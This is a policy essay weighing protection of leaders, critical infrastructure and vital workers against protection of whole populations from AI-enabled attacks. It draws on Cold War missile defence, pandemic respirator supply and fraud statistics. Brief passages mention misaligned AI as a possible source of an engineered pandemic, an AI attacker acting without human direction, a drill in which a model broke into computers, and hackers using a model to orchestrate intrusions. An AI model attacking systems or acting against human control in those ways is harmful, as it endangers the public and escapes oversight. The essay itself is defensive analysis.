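# Defending leaders and infrastructure, or whole populations, against AI-enabled attacks

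## What it means to choose whom a defence protects

Selective defence protects a few chosen targets, such as political leaders, power stations or the workers who keep food and water moving. Population defence tries to cover everyone in a country, or everyone in the world. Any government preparing for an attack has to settle somewhere between the two, because nobody can protect everyone against everything. American officials argued about this choice in the 1950s and 1960s, when the threat was a Soviet missile, and health planners have much the same argument whenever a vaccine runs short. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the argument by making several kinds of attack cheaper and faster, which lengthens the list of people and places that might need a defence.

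Respirator supplies illustrate this choice. Against a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza, ordinary disposable masks would not keep indoor workers safe. Those who had to leave home would need tight-fitting rubber masks with replaceable filters, or hoods that a small fan supplies with clean air. In *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) estimated how many of these the United States could find in the first three months of such a pandemic. Hospital, military and national stockpiles hold about 1.5 million. The country could not do without about 27 million of its workers, who would need about 33 million respirators because some respirators would need replacing. Adding the stock of every manufacturer, retailer and private workplace would raise the supply to 7.1 million. These figures are rough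 because they rest on market reports, old surveys and many assumptions, but even the highest estimate of supply, 12 million, is below the lowest estimate of need, 16 million.

Nurses and power station crews have an obvious claim to the 1.5 million respirators. The study's figures also suggest a case for equipping the people who make and deliver more respirators. These workers would need about 270,000, and the national stockpiles hold about 440,000, but the ranges around these figures overlap, so even this small group might go short. Equipping them first would leave most truck drivers and water engineers exposed for a time, with the aim of supplying those drivers and engineers later.

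Tools for defending software are also scarce. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic says it gave about 200 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, but expected that hundreds of thousands would need such tools.

### How strong, and how many

Choosing whom a defence protects means deciding how strong an attack it must stop and how many people or things it must cover. These questions are easy to confuse, and the best-known vocabulary for the subject does not separate them.

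In the 1960s Americans debated whether to build a "thin" or a "thick" defence against ballistic missiles. Time's *The Missing Card*, a report from 1967, used the words to describe strength: a thin shield would blunt a Chinese strike, and a thick one would cope with an all-out Soviet attack. The State Department's Office of the Historian, in its summary of the declassified papers, calls the terms misleading. The plans for Nike-X, the Army's interceptor system, also differed in coverage. The thin version would have covered 15 or 25 cities and the thick version 25 or 50. "Thin" could therefore mean that a defence would stop few missiles or that it would protect few cities. The terms are clearer if they refer only to the size of the attack a defence can stop, regardless of how many people it protects.

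A defence can cover a whole country but protect it only weakly. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966, McNamara explained that about a dozen batteries of a new long-range interceptor could give some cover to the entire country. A limited system, at about $4 billion, might hold American deaths from a Chinese attack below two million if China had 75 missiles, and perhaps to zero if it had no more than 25. But he expected no meaningful reduction in damage from a heavy Soviet attack on the cities, because the Soviet Union would respond by adding missiles. Most of the examples of other combinations of coverage and strength come from CSIS's *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*, a history from a Washington think tank.

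| | Selective: a few targets | Wide: the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin: stops a small attack** | The system under construction around Moscow in 1966, good against a limited attack on the Moscow area and unable to cope with a very heavy one (McNamara) | Sentinel, the American plan of 1967 against a small Chinese arsenal (CSIS) |
| **Thick: stops a large attack** | Safeguard, the 1969 plan to defend fields of missile silos against a Soviet strike (CSIS) | The last phase of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which aspired to the population's survival in full-scale nuclear war; the United States never built it (CSIS) |

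A system's place in the table depends partly on what counts as success. McNamara thought the limited deployment could save 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles from a heavy Soviet attack. That is a good result for a missile field, since the surviving missiles can still retaliate, but a city's defence has failed if even a few warheads get through. The same interceptors can therefore provide a thick defence for silos and a thin one for people. Rostow (1967), in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, made use of this when he told the president that the thin system against China would also protect Minuteman from Soviet attack "to a significant degree".

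Whether a defence covers a whole population also depends on where one draws the border. *The four pillars*, a plan by Andrew Snyder-Beattie's team at the foundation Open Philanthropy for defending against biological catastrophe, points out that Finland and Switzerland have shelters for all their citizens. That is population defence within each country, but together the shelters would hold about 0.2 percent of humanity.

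The two questions apply to respirators as well as to missiles. Strength here is the protection factor, which measures how much a mask cuts the particles reaching the wearer's lungs. *The four pillars* gives a disposable N95 mask a factor of roughly 10 to 100, for a dollar or less. A reusable rubber respirator has a factor of 100 to 1,000 or more and costs $20 to $80. A fan-powered hood reaches about 10,000 and costs $600 to $2,500. Two billion dollars would buy 40 million rubber respirators at $50 each, or two million hoods at $1,000. The United States holds little protection, and most of it is weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* counted about 540 million disposable masks in the national stockpile as of 2022. If some 50 million essential workers each used one a day, the masks would last about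 ten days.

### Who and what goes on the list

Selective defence needs a list, and most of the usual entries turn out to be hard to define.

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would endanger life, public order or the working of the state. American law defines it as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, a briefing for Congress, traces that wording to an Act of 2001 and lists defining and identifying such infrastructure as an enduring concern. Auburn University (2025) argues that the United States has broadened the term so much over thirty years that it has lost much of its use for setting priorities. This could happen because the legal definition sets a threshold but does not rank the systems above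 it. A regional hospital and the operator of a national grid may both qualify, so the definition does not help a planner who has money to protect only one of them. Anthropic's test for choosing its partners was at least numerical. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Vital workers are a narrower group than the "essential workers" of the COVID-19 years, of whom the United States had about 55 million. Mulhall and colleagues define them as the minimum number of workers who are necessary for the basic functioning of society and probably cannot work from home. Their upper estimate is about 45 million, which includes everyone in farming and health care. Their lower estimate is about 14 million, which assumes that restaurants and shops close, food is delivered to people's homes, and only one health worker in five is counted as vital. The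 choice between these estimates depends on how bare a life the public would tolerate, and for how long, and it changes the cost of protection threefold.

Essential workers also need to trust their protective equipment, as well as have it. *Securing civilization against catastrophic pandemics* warns that societies will collapse if too many essential workers die or refuse to work. Refusal is a real possibility. Mulhall and colleagues note that during the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12 percent, largely because people feared infection.

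Which leaders a defence should cover, and who else it must include, depends on what the leaders are being protected for. American planners in the 1960s used the term National Command Authority for the president, the president's successors, and senior officers of departments such as State and Defense. The Defense Department's civilian chiefs proposed a deep bunker for them near Washington, but its size was disputed. According to the Office of the Historian, the heads of the armed services objected that a bunker for 50 people would only keep its occupants alive, because it had no room for the full command and the staff it needed. They thought even 300 places too few for military purposes. Congress gave little money, and by 1966 the project was virtually dead. If the aim is continuity of government, meaning lawful authority that goes on working after leaders die or lose contact, then protection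 has to cover aides, communications and successors. Such plans prepare for decapitation, an attempt to disable a state by killing or capturing those who run it.

Anyone or anything on the list can receive active defence, which stops an attack before it does harm, or passive defence, which helps the target survive it. Interceptor missiles and software that detects and blocks intruders are active defences. Shelters, respirators and backup generators are passive. According to CSIS, the 1957 Gaither report, written by a presidential advisory committee, was among the earliest arguments for active defence of both bomber bases and cities. McNamara wanted fallout shelters alongside any interceptors. One good reason, given in his memorandum, is that short-range interceptors can protect cities but leave the country between them open to attack, and wind can carry fallout from there into the cities.

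### What AI adds to each kind of attack

The attacks at issue are cyberattacks, biological attacks, attacks with drones and missiles, and persuasion or impersonation. All of them are older than modern AI, but AI can change their cost, speed, number, and how closely an attacker can tailor them to a particular victim, though not all four equally in every case.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, which AI makes faster and more numerous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Scaling Intelligence* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found 271 vulnerabilities in a single evaluation with Mythos, work that would have taken elite researchers years. Mozilla was looking for flaws to fix, but an attacker can use the same ability to find flaws to exploit. The article also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which counted 89 percent more AI-enabled operations by adversaries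 than a year earlier. That figure deserves more caution, because a security company can count only the operations it notices. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the company and its first partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that the slow step was now checking, reporting and repairing them, so finding flaws faster helps defenders only if repairs keep up.

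In biology, AI mainly increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, because it can supply knowledge that used to take years of specialist training. According to Lawfare, a national security publication, an attacker still needs synthetic DNA, a laboratory and a means of delivery, but these barriers are much lower than they were and still falling. The number of capable people matters more here than it would for most weapons. A contagious pathogen multiplies without further help from the attacker, so one success among many attempts could be enough.

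AI lets attackers use more drones and missiles with fewer trained people, because software that steers a craft and recognises objects allows a small crew to run many at once. Defenders, meanwhile, have a finite stock of interceptors. Still, CSIS's *The Enduring Role of Fires on the Modern Battlefield* warns against this kind of forecast. Commentators have taken the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East as proof that one traditional weapon after another is obsolete, and such predictions are "almost invariably premature".

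Attacks that rely on persuasion or impersonation gain the most from being tailored to their targets. A forger with AI can imitate a familiar voice or writing style and produce a different message for each recipient with almost no extra effort. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, describes crises in which recycled video, fake audio and AI-generated images flood social media, and judges that detection tools are not keeping up. Impersonation also complicates the idea of protecting leaders, because a false order in a minister's voice harms the people who obey it even if the minister is safe.

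Some defences can be more selective than others. Short-range interceptors protect a particular place, and a respirator protects its wearer. A software fix, once made, can protect every machine that installs it, at little extra cost. When only some people are protected against an infectious disease, the others can still pass it to the protected people's families.

In an AI-enabled attack, people use AI to plan, carry out or enlarge the attack, whereas an AI attacker is an AI system that attacks without a person directing it. The hacking group GTG-1002 used one of Anthropic's models to orchestrate its operations, but people directed them, so they were AI-enabled attacks. Just Security, a law and policy publication, observes that Anthropic discovered the group and cut it off only because the hackers had used a proprietary model, whose use the company could see.

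Whether an attack counts as a human's or an AI's depends on who decided to attack, not on how autonomously the AI acted. Nouri mentions a 2025 test in which Anthropic's Opus 4 broke into several computers unassisted, but this was a drill that people had set up. *Protecting against vital worker shortages in extreme pandemics*, a post from the research group that led the respirator study, makes the same distinction by listing misaligned AI (AI whose goals are not those its makers intended) separately from states and non-state groups as a possible source of an engineered pandemic. The distinction matters for deterrence, which McNamara called the foundation of American security. Deterrence works on an enemy with something to lose, and it is not obvious what an AI attacker would have to lose.

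### Three positions

Some think defenders should protect leaders, critical infrastructure and vital workers first, because these keep everyone else alive and protecting them would allow time for wider measures. Others think protection should cover the whole population from the start, because people outside that core are also worth protecting and are easy to attack. A third group thinks neither approach would withstand a capable AI attacker, so effort should go into preventing one from arising.

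Actual policies mix the first two. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) calls for civil defence, meaning efforts to mobilise and protect citizens, and in the same sentence for hardening critical sectors of the economy. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) vows that no adversary or danger should be able to hold America at risk, which sounds like a promise to everybody. An executive order of the same month, as SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* reports, directs a plan to harden critical infrastructure against AI-enabled threats. A government can want both. The disagreement begins when it has to decide what comes first and what to leave out, and it turns on these points:

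- What does wider coverage cost? The usual measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender must spend to cancel one unit of the attacker's spending. If the ratio is well above one, an attacker with a similar budget can outspend the shield.
- Where do attackers go when some targets become harder? Target substitution is the shift to softer ones. If it is common, selective defence moves some of the harm onto those it leaves out.
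- Can a protected core keep a society running while everyone else waits at home, falls ill or goes without power?
- Do leaders who are safe themselves go on serving people who are not?
- Would any of these defences hold against an AI system that attacks on its own, and if not, are they still worth having against people?

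## The case for protecting leaders, infrastructure and vital workers first

People who want to protect leaders, infrastructure and vital workers first worry about what everyone else would lose if these failed. They rarely think the people they would protect first matter more than anyone else. Their four main arguments come from missile defence, cyber defence and pandemic planning, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

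### Budgets run out

No air defence can protect the entire United States all the time, according to Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at CSIS. He was discussing President Trump's proposed national missile shield in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ missile defense plan could cost $1.2 trillion*. Karako said the government would therefore rank its critical assets and give the most protection to those ranked highest.

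Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), faces the same limit in cyber defence. CISA helps American companies and public bodies protect critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*, Andersen said in September 2026 that the government cannot protect every system equally, so CISA would put public health and safety, the economy, national security and critical infrastructure first. These categories leave out very little, so they don't provide much of a ranking. But CISA does have a shortage, having lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the second Trump administration.

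The case for selective defence needs two claims, that resources are scarce and that strong protection in a few places is worth more than weak protection everywhere. Without the second, a government short of money could just as well spread what it has evenly. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a doctrine by Estonian officials, bankers and engineers, argues that a state that defends every asset to the same standard defends none of them well.

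Whether they are right depends on how protection grows with effort. Suppose keeping a competent attacker out of a hospital's network takes ten specialists, and a country has a hundred hospitals and two hundred specialists. Two specialists per hospital would not keep a competent attacker out of any of them, so it is clearly better to put ten in each of twenty hospitals. But some measures, such as changing default passwords, bring most of their benefit with little effort, and it makes little sense to reserve those for twenty hospitals. Raieste and colleagues accept this and want a minimum standard for every regulated organisation.

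Attackers have limited resources too. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *The Invisible Backbone* that no attacker could disrupt all American critical infrastructure at once. Attackers have to choose, and they often look for the targets with the greatest consequences, the weakest defences and the lowest risk of escalation. Selective defence relies on attackers giving the most weight to consequences, and it is less likely to work if they mainly want easy targets.

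### Everyone depends on a few functions

Protecting a few targets can benefit everyone. Defending a waterworks protects the water supply of every household it serves. If it fails, even a family with its own shelter and masks runs out of water. Money spent on defending the waterworks therefore protects far more people than the same money spent on one street.

Raieste and colleagues build their doctrine on this dependence. They call the functions that a country cannot lose for even an hour the Minimum Viable State. A function belongs there only if losing it would, within minutes or hours, directly threaten life, public order, constitutional continuity, the state's authority, financial settlement or trust on a national scale. Political importance is not enough, and neither is usefulness. If a service has an acceptable reduced mode, such as paper forms for a week, it belongs lower down. They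 sort the whole country into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Tolerable interruption | What the state requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum Viable State | Population registers, control of the grid and water supply, emergency lines, central-bank settlement | Minutes | Continuous independent audit and a rehearsed fallback |
| Regulated essential services | Taxes and benefits, customs, ports, large banks | Hours to days | Legal security duties, audits and published recovery targets |
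| Wider economy | Small firms, local-government back offices, consumer services | Best effort, with limits | A basic security standard, enforced through procurement, insurance and consumer law |

For each function in the top tier, the government would keep a register of what the function depends on, who supplies it and what the country would use if the supplier vanished. It would also have to practise using the substitute, because an untested one might not work. In 2017, a flaw in the chip of Estonia's national identity card forced the country to suspend the certificates on some 750,000 cards. Estonia kept functioning because people had another way to prove who they were. The episode supports having substitutes at least as much as hardening, since the card itself failed.

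The Estonian authors want the top tier to rely on a common set of services for identity, signatures and official records. They acknowledge that the more that depends on these services, the more an attacker gains by breaking them, so they propose spending more on the common set and running several versions built on different technology. They also warn that an attacker can enter through a neglected system at the edge and use shared logins to reach the systems that matter. If so, a state that protects only its core has not fully protected the core, and some of the money for it has to go to the systems around it.

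### A small core buys time for the rest

The argument about time is clearest in the four-pillars plan, the strategy against biological catastrophe from Andrew Snyder-Beattie's team. The pillars are protective equipment, buildings that keep germs out, early detection, and fast development of vaccines and drugs. The case for starting with essential workers goes like this:

1. In a lethal pandemic most people can stay at home for a while, but somebody has to go out and run the power stations, waterworks and hospitals.
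2. A government can stockpile respirators for those workers in advance, because a good filter works against germs that nobody has yet seen. It cannot stockpile a vaccine against an unknown germ.
3. Workers who stay healthy keep industry going.
4. Industry can then make more equipment, and eventually vaccines and drugs, for everyone else.

The plan favours essential workers because of what they will produce. The same reason applies to equipping respirator makers early. A respirator worn by someone who could have stayed at home protects only that person and those nearby.

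Snyder-Beattie's team wants the world to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most people would have caught it. If infections double every three days, that means noticing the pathogen when about 0.1 percent of people have had it, because nine or ten more doublings would take it through most of the population. A month is long enough to hand out stockpiled masks, but very unlikely to be long enough to make masks for billions of people. A small stockpile is therefore much more useful than its size suggests, provided that it exists beforehand. The team thinks that equipment, protected buildings and detection could be within reach by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion, though this is a hopeful estimate from people who are promoting the plan.

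The plan's weakness is that it assumes everyone else can wait safely. Staying at home and keeping apart may be enough against a disease that passes from person to person. But the plan also considers mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's ordinary molecules. These might survive in soil and dust, so they could reach people who never left the house. Households would then need clean indoor air at about the same time as workers needed respirators, and neither could safely wait for the other. The case for protecting a small core first is therefore strong for a severe pandemic of a familiar kind but weaker for mirror bacteria, the worst threat the plan considers.

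Anthropic applied similar reasoning to software when it released Mythos early to selected organisations, so that the software the most people depend on could be fixed before attackers had equally good tools.

### A state that can still decide can repair the damage

The harm an attack does depends heavily on how long its effects last. A blackout that is a nuisance for an hour kills people if it lasts two weeks. To shorten it, someone has to decide which region gets the spare transformer, which network to disconnect and which allies to ask for help. That person needs lawful authority and a working line to the people who will carry out the order, who in turn need some way to tell that it is genuine. Without these, every other failure lasts longer. Command should therefore be protected early, even though commanders are few and most of them do not run essential services themselves.

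Raieste and colleagues add that an attacker waging a sustained cyber campaign against a democracy usually wants to make the country look broken to its own citizens and the government look slow, rather than to cause destruction. They therefore judge a defence by whether attacks become "non-decisive", meaning that they still happen but do not paralyse the state. Two of their proposals directly concern command. Lawmakers would give defenders the power to act within hours, under conditions set in advance and with court review afterwards. Each ministry would have one official channel, so that citizens could check whether a minister's video was real. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*, the American agency CISA plans to expand the priority telephone and satellite services that officials use in emergencies.

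All these measures protect the ability to command but do little for any particular commander, and powers granted in advance make individual leaders less necessary. This is a good argument for secure communications, clear succession and trained deputies. Justifying a bunker for a president would also require showing that the president adds something in the crisis that a deputy with working communications would not. The old case for defending missile silos is similar, because weapons that survive a first strike can deter it.

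### A first stage or a permanent ranking

Most advocates of selective defence present it as a first stage. The four-pillars plan starts with essential workers and then covers ordinary homes, with a target for each. Most of the world's critical workers should be able to get a good respirator within 24 hours, and a randomly chosen group of people should be able to make a building safe within two weeks by following instructions. Anthropic also expected the need for tools like Mythos to reach far beyond its first partners. Raieste and colleagues propose six moves, the first of which is choosing what must not fail. Later moves include the minimum standard for all regulated organisations and cyber-safety lessons from school age.

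But their tiers are permanent. Under the doctrine, a small firm in the bottom tier gets the basic standard this year and every year after. Karako's ranking of assets is also permanent, because he does not think any system could cover the whole country all the time.

A promise to extend protection to more people later is much more believable when the shortage is of respirators than when it is of skilled network defenders. Factories can make more respirators, and one made this year will still work against next year's germ, so the supply can eventually reach people who were not protected at first. Network defenders face attackers who are also improving, so by the time the state can protect the second tier as well as it protects the first, the first may need more. Governments that promise to extend protection later ought to say which kind of shortage they face.

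### How a list of 160 sites became 77,069

All four arguments assume that someone can list who and what to protect first. The sceptics' best evidence is the United States' attempt to draw up such a list.

In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose 160 sites where an attack could have national consequences, chiefly great loss of life or catastrophic economic damage. Congress wanted a prioritised list, and officials expanded this one to 1,849 sites. They then asked the states for suggestions, and by February 2004 the list had 28,368 entries. After another request it had 77,069 and was called the National Asset Database.

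The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) lists entries such as Old MacDonald's petting zoo, a bean festival, a flea market, a casket company and the beach at the end of a street. The database also had 1,305 casinos and 163 water parks. Indiana had the most entries of any state, 8,591, compared with 5,687 for New York and 3,212 for California. New York had listed 739 subway stations separately, while California had entered the San Francisco Bay Area's whole rail system as one item. New York had only 2 percent of the nation's banking and finance entries. The states had marked 11,018 entries as nationally significant and 32,631 as not significant, and the rest were undecided.

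This happened because officials kept the criteria general, encouraged states to send anything they thought important, and accepted every submission. Yet the inspectors thought the database was probably missing important things too. Florida, for instance, had left out its schools, although they serve as shelters in natural disasters.

The oddest entries are also more reasonable than they look. The Mule Day Parade in Columbia, Tennessee, became one of the best-known examples of waste, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the week-long event draws more than 200,000 spectators. It also notes that officials first asked states to consider anything whose loss would mean catastrophic loss of life or catastrophic economic loss. A crowd of that size fits the first criterion, even though the parade does not belong on a list of systems the country cannot do without. Officials were using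 one list to record both where many people might die, which is a matter for population defence, and what everyone depends on, which is a matter for selective defence. It is not surprising that the combined list had no obvious limit.

DHS replied that its critics had misunderstood, and that the database was an inventory from which officials drew shorter lists of critical assets. That is a fair answer to the jokes about petting zoos, but the shorter lists had problems too. The department had ranked the 1,849 sites and later decided that the ranking was unreliable. The length of the critical list is also uncertain. The 2007 edition of the Congressional Research Service's briefing puts it at about 600 assets, and another edition at about 2,200.

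### From sites to functions

In 2019 CISA began to focus on the functions the country needs, wherever they happen and whoever performs them. CISA (2019) explained that earlier programmes had looked at assets and organisations, and had paid too little attention to the systems and functions that connect them. CISA's *National Critical Functions* (2019) defines such functions in nearly the same words that the 2001 law uses for critical infrastructure.

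CISA's *National Critical Functions Set* groups 55 functions under the headings "connect", "distribute", "manage" and "supply". They include transmitting electricity, routing internet traffic and providing the satellite signals that phones and ships use to find their position. In a memo reported by Federal News Network, Bob Kolasky, who ran the work at CISA, called the functions a "foundational shift" because they cut across the 16 sectors into which the government had traditionally divided critical infrastructure.

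Like the law's definition, this one still sets a threshold without ranking the functions that meet it. CISA intended to rank them next, in a tiered risk register. Seven years later, its 2030 strategy still has the agency supporting White House work on a National Risk Register.

### Whether AI belongs on the list

In August 2026 ARI proposed that the president add AI to the list of critical infrastructure sectors as a separate sector. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that this would give the industry access to federal services, tools and resources, with CISA as the lead agency.

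ARI uses a test that CISA devised. A candidate must be a coherent group of assets or systems with a common function, whose disruption would be debilitating. Existing rules must also fail to manage its risks, and the sector must stand to gain from closer coordination with government. Two earlier candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy, did not get a designation in 2024. Officials said space was already part of so many sectors that it made little sense as a separate one, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough.

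ARI thinks AI passes where those two did not, because no agency has authority over AI's risks and some of them, such as the theft of a trained model, have no parallel elsewhere. ARI also makes a good argument that a handful of companies make the models on which many other products run, so one compromised model could cause problems in all of them. Selective defence makes sense for that kind of target. But the objection to space also applies to AI, perhaps more strongly, since AI is already part of many sectors. ARI's own examples range from drug reviews to fraud detection.

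*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes how operators increasingly need AI to manage the power grid, while AI needs the grid to run its data centres. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. These are serious reasons to protect some AI systems. But the mutual dependence also makes the sector's boundary unclear, since ARI would include the power plants and fibre lines built for data centres. ARI therefore wants officials to identify the systemically important organisations within the sector, which means drawing up another list.

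### Whether functions are easier to rank

Supporters of selective defence can reply, with good reason, that the National Asset Database failed because it ranked places, and that functions are easier to rank. The Estonian test is based on how soon people would be harmed if a function stopped, and whether there is a tolerable substitute. Officials in Indiana and California who could not agree on what counted as a site would probably agree that losing emergency dispatch would matter within minutes and losing tax collection within days.

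But protecting a function such as "transmit electricity" means spending money on particular assets. When CISA (2021) set out to study its 55 functions, it broke each one down into smaller functions, then systems, assets and components, which brought it back to physical things. Priorities are easier to set within a single function, because engineers can ask which parts would stop the service if they failed and how long each would take to replace. Large power transformers can take months or even years to replace, so they rank well above most other substation equipment. No such calculation compares a transformer with a payment system, so the choice between them remains political.

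The other problem is the length of the list. Its 55 functions, which include moving cargo by road, rail, air and sea, leave out little of the economy. Raieste and colleagues would have the law cap the top tier at a realistic size, a limit DHS lacked when it accepted every submission. But the proposal dates from 2026, and nobody yet knows whether legislators would keep to the cap once hospitals, ports and AI companies asked to be included.

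The American record suggests that a government can draw up a very short list of what to protect. The 160 sites of 2003 were chosen using explicit criteria, and inspectors mainly criticized what officials added afterwards. The ranking of 1,849 sites did not hold up when the department itself reviewed it. A government can probably identify a few dozen functions to protect and the parts they cannot run without, but so far it has no good example to follow for reliably ranking thousands of places.

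## The case for protecting the whole population

A government that means to protect everyone does not need a list of what to protect, so it avoids the trouble American officials had when petting zoos and bean festivals ended up on theirs. Supporters of population defence also have stronger reasons than convenience, the oldest of which concerns the purpose of government.

### What a state owes its citizens

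American strategists of the 1960s disagreed about what missile interceptors should protect. In *Why ABM?* (1969), a book on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), Herman Kahn argued for a thin system, Albert Wohlstetter for defending the nuclear forces, and Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, for defending the population. In *For the ABM*, Brennan (1969) supported Safeguard, which would protect missiles that held other people's lives hostage, but he thought it far too small. He wanted both the United States and the Soviet Union to build much larger systems that would save lives. "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians", he wrote (quoted in The Atlas Society's *the moral necessity of missile defense*), and he expected the Soviets to prefer live Russians to dead Americans.

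American strategy then relied on "assured destruction", the ability to devastate the Soviet Union even after a Soviet first strike. *Alternatives to Assured Destruction*, a report for the Pentagon (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972), quotes two of Brennan's objections. His political objection was that the Constitution requires the government to provide for the common defence, and Americans had not created a Department of Defense to make themselves hostages. He compared the policy to an agreement that let each superpower plant nuclear mines under the other's cities. The mines would deter an attack much as missiles do, but most citizens would revolt at the idea. His moral objection was that governments might tolerate for a while a system designed to exterminate millions of innocent people if it failed, but they should look for a way out of it.

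Brennan also cited McNamara's estimates that 120 million Americans would die in some possible wars of the mid-1970s without a missile defence. With a defence costing $10 billion to $20 billion, 10 to 40 million would die. If such a war came, the defence would have cost roughly $100 to $250 per life saved. Brennan thought the economy might then recover in five to ten years. The casualty estimates assume that the Soviet Union would not enlarge its attack in response to the defence, but McNamara expected that it would.

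McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, doubted that such differences mattered. He wrote that any real political leader would see one hydrogen bomb on one city as a catastrophic blunder, and ten bombs on ten cities as a disaster beyond history. This is a good account of what deters leaders, but Brennan was asking what happens to everyone else if deterrence fails, and to them the difference between 120 million deaths and 40 million is enormous.

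A duty to protect everyone leaves open how a government should do it. Defending the waterworks first, for example, can serve every household. Brennan himself accepted thin systems as a step towards thick ones. But the duty counts against permanent tiers like those in the Estonian doctrine, because people in the bottom tier could fairly ask when they would be protected.

### Ordinary people are now worth attacking

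Most people have had some protection from skilled criminals because attacking them was not worth the effort. An attack for profit makes sense when the potential gain, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the cost of trying. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If each attempt takes $500 of a skilled person's time, only victims with more than $500,000 to lose are worth attacking. If software cuts the cost to 50 cents, that threshold falls to $500.

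According to Raieste and colleagues, each additional cyberattack attempt took months of expert work in 2018, so attackers picked a few targets carefully. By 2026, they write, an attempt took hours of computing, and attackers could run many tailored attempts at once. The researchers give no prices, but if they are even roughly right, hardening banks and ministries does nothing to restore the protection ordinary people used to have because attacking them was unprofitable.

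Attacks on individuals are already profitable. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) included a section on AI in its annual report for the first time in 2026. The centre received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about $40,000 per complaint, roughly twice the average for all internet crime. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for most of the losses, $632 million. The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. One likely reason is that people who never realise a voice was artificial will not mention AI in their complaints.

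Still, the confirmed AI cases made up only about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing to internet crime that year. People aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion of the total, according to AARP, which campaigns for older Americans. Few of them would be on any government's list of vital workers.

Other counts are larger. The US Federal Trade Commission put individuals' fraud losses at $15.9 billion in 2025, up 27 percent (Apetrei, 2026, *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*). The Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimates that victims in 42 countries lost $442 billion (PYMNTS, 2026, *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance*; the figure is correct in the article's text but not in its headline).

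By contrast, the research firm Javelin found that American scam losses fell by 45 percent in 2025, from $19.5 billion to $10.7 billion, as Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline, but the risks are growing* reports. Javelin attributes the fall to criminals who steal information now and use it for fraud later, and does not think that people are safer. It also found that the number of people in whose names criminals had opened new accounts rose from 4.2 million to 5.4 million. These studies count different things, so it is hard to say whether Americans lost more or less to scams in 2025 than in 2024. Even the lowest estimate is above $10 billion, which is ample evidence that attacking ordinary people in bulk is profitable, though there is much less evidence that AI is the reason.

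Protecting individuals can also be worth the cost. Since 2024, the FBI has identified and warned victims of ongoing cryptocurrency scams. HSToday reports that the bureau has reached more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by over $500 million, or about $60,000 per person warned.

### The public is part of the infrastructure

Infrastructure serves the public, but it also depends on the public for much of what keeps it working, starting with labour. Selective defence overlooks this dependence. A power station worker who wears a respirator on shift can still catch an infection from family at dinner, and workers may not come in at all if their children have no water.

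The public also owns many machines. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers interfered with internet-connected refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets. Some units reached 50°C, food spoiled and several stores reported fires, according to Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*. Nobody has confirmed that the attackers used AI. No single shop would be on a national list, but a country that lost enough of them at once would have trouble feeding itself. Raieste and colleagues accept that the country can tolerate the failure of any one firm in their bottom tier, but not of many at once.

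Public trust may be the hardest of these to protect centrally. Raieste and colleagues expect a hostile campaign to disrupt services, then spread false information and demoralise officials, until citizens stop trusting the state. A government can secure its ministries and still lose that trust, which depends on what millions of people believe. Ordinary fraud already does some of this damage. Criminals posing as government officials took $797.9 million from Americans in 2025, by IC3's count, and Javelin found that many people now hesitate to respond to genuine fraud alerts from their banks. People who ignore their bank's warnings may also ignore emergency messages from the government.

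### "Armor the sheep"

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a programme he calls defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to favour those among them that spread power widely. His model is democratic Switzerland, as opposed to the feudal world of lords and castles.

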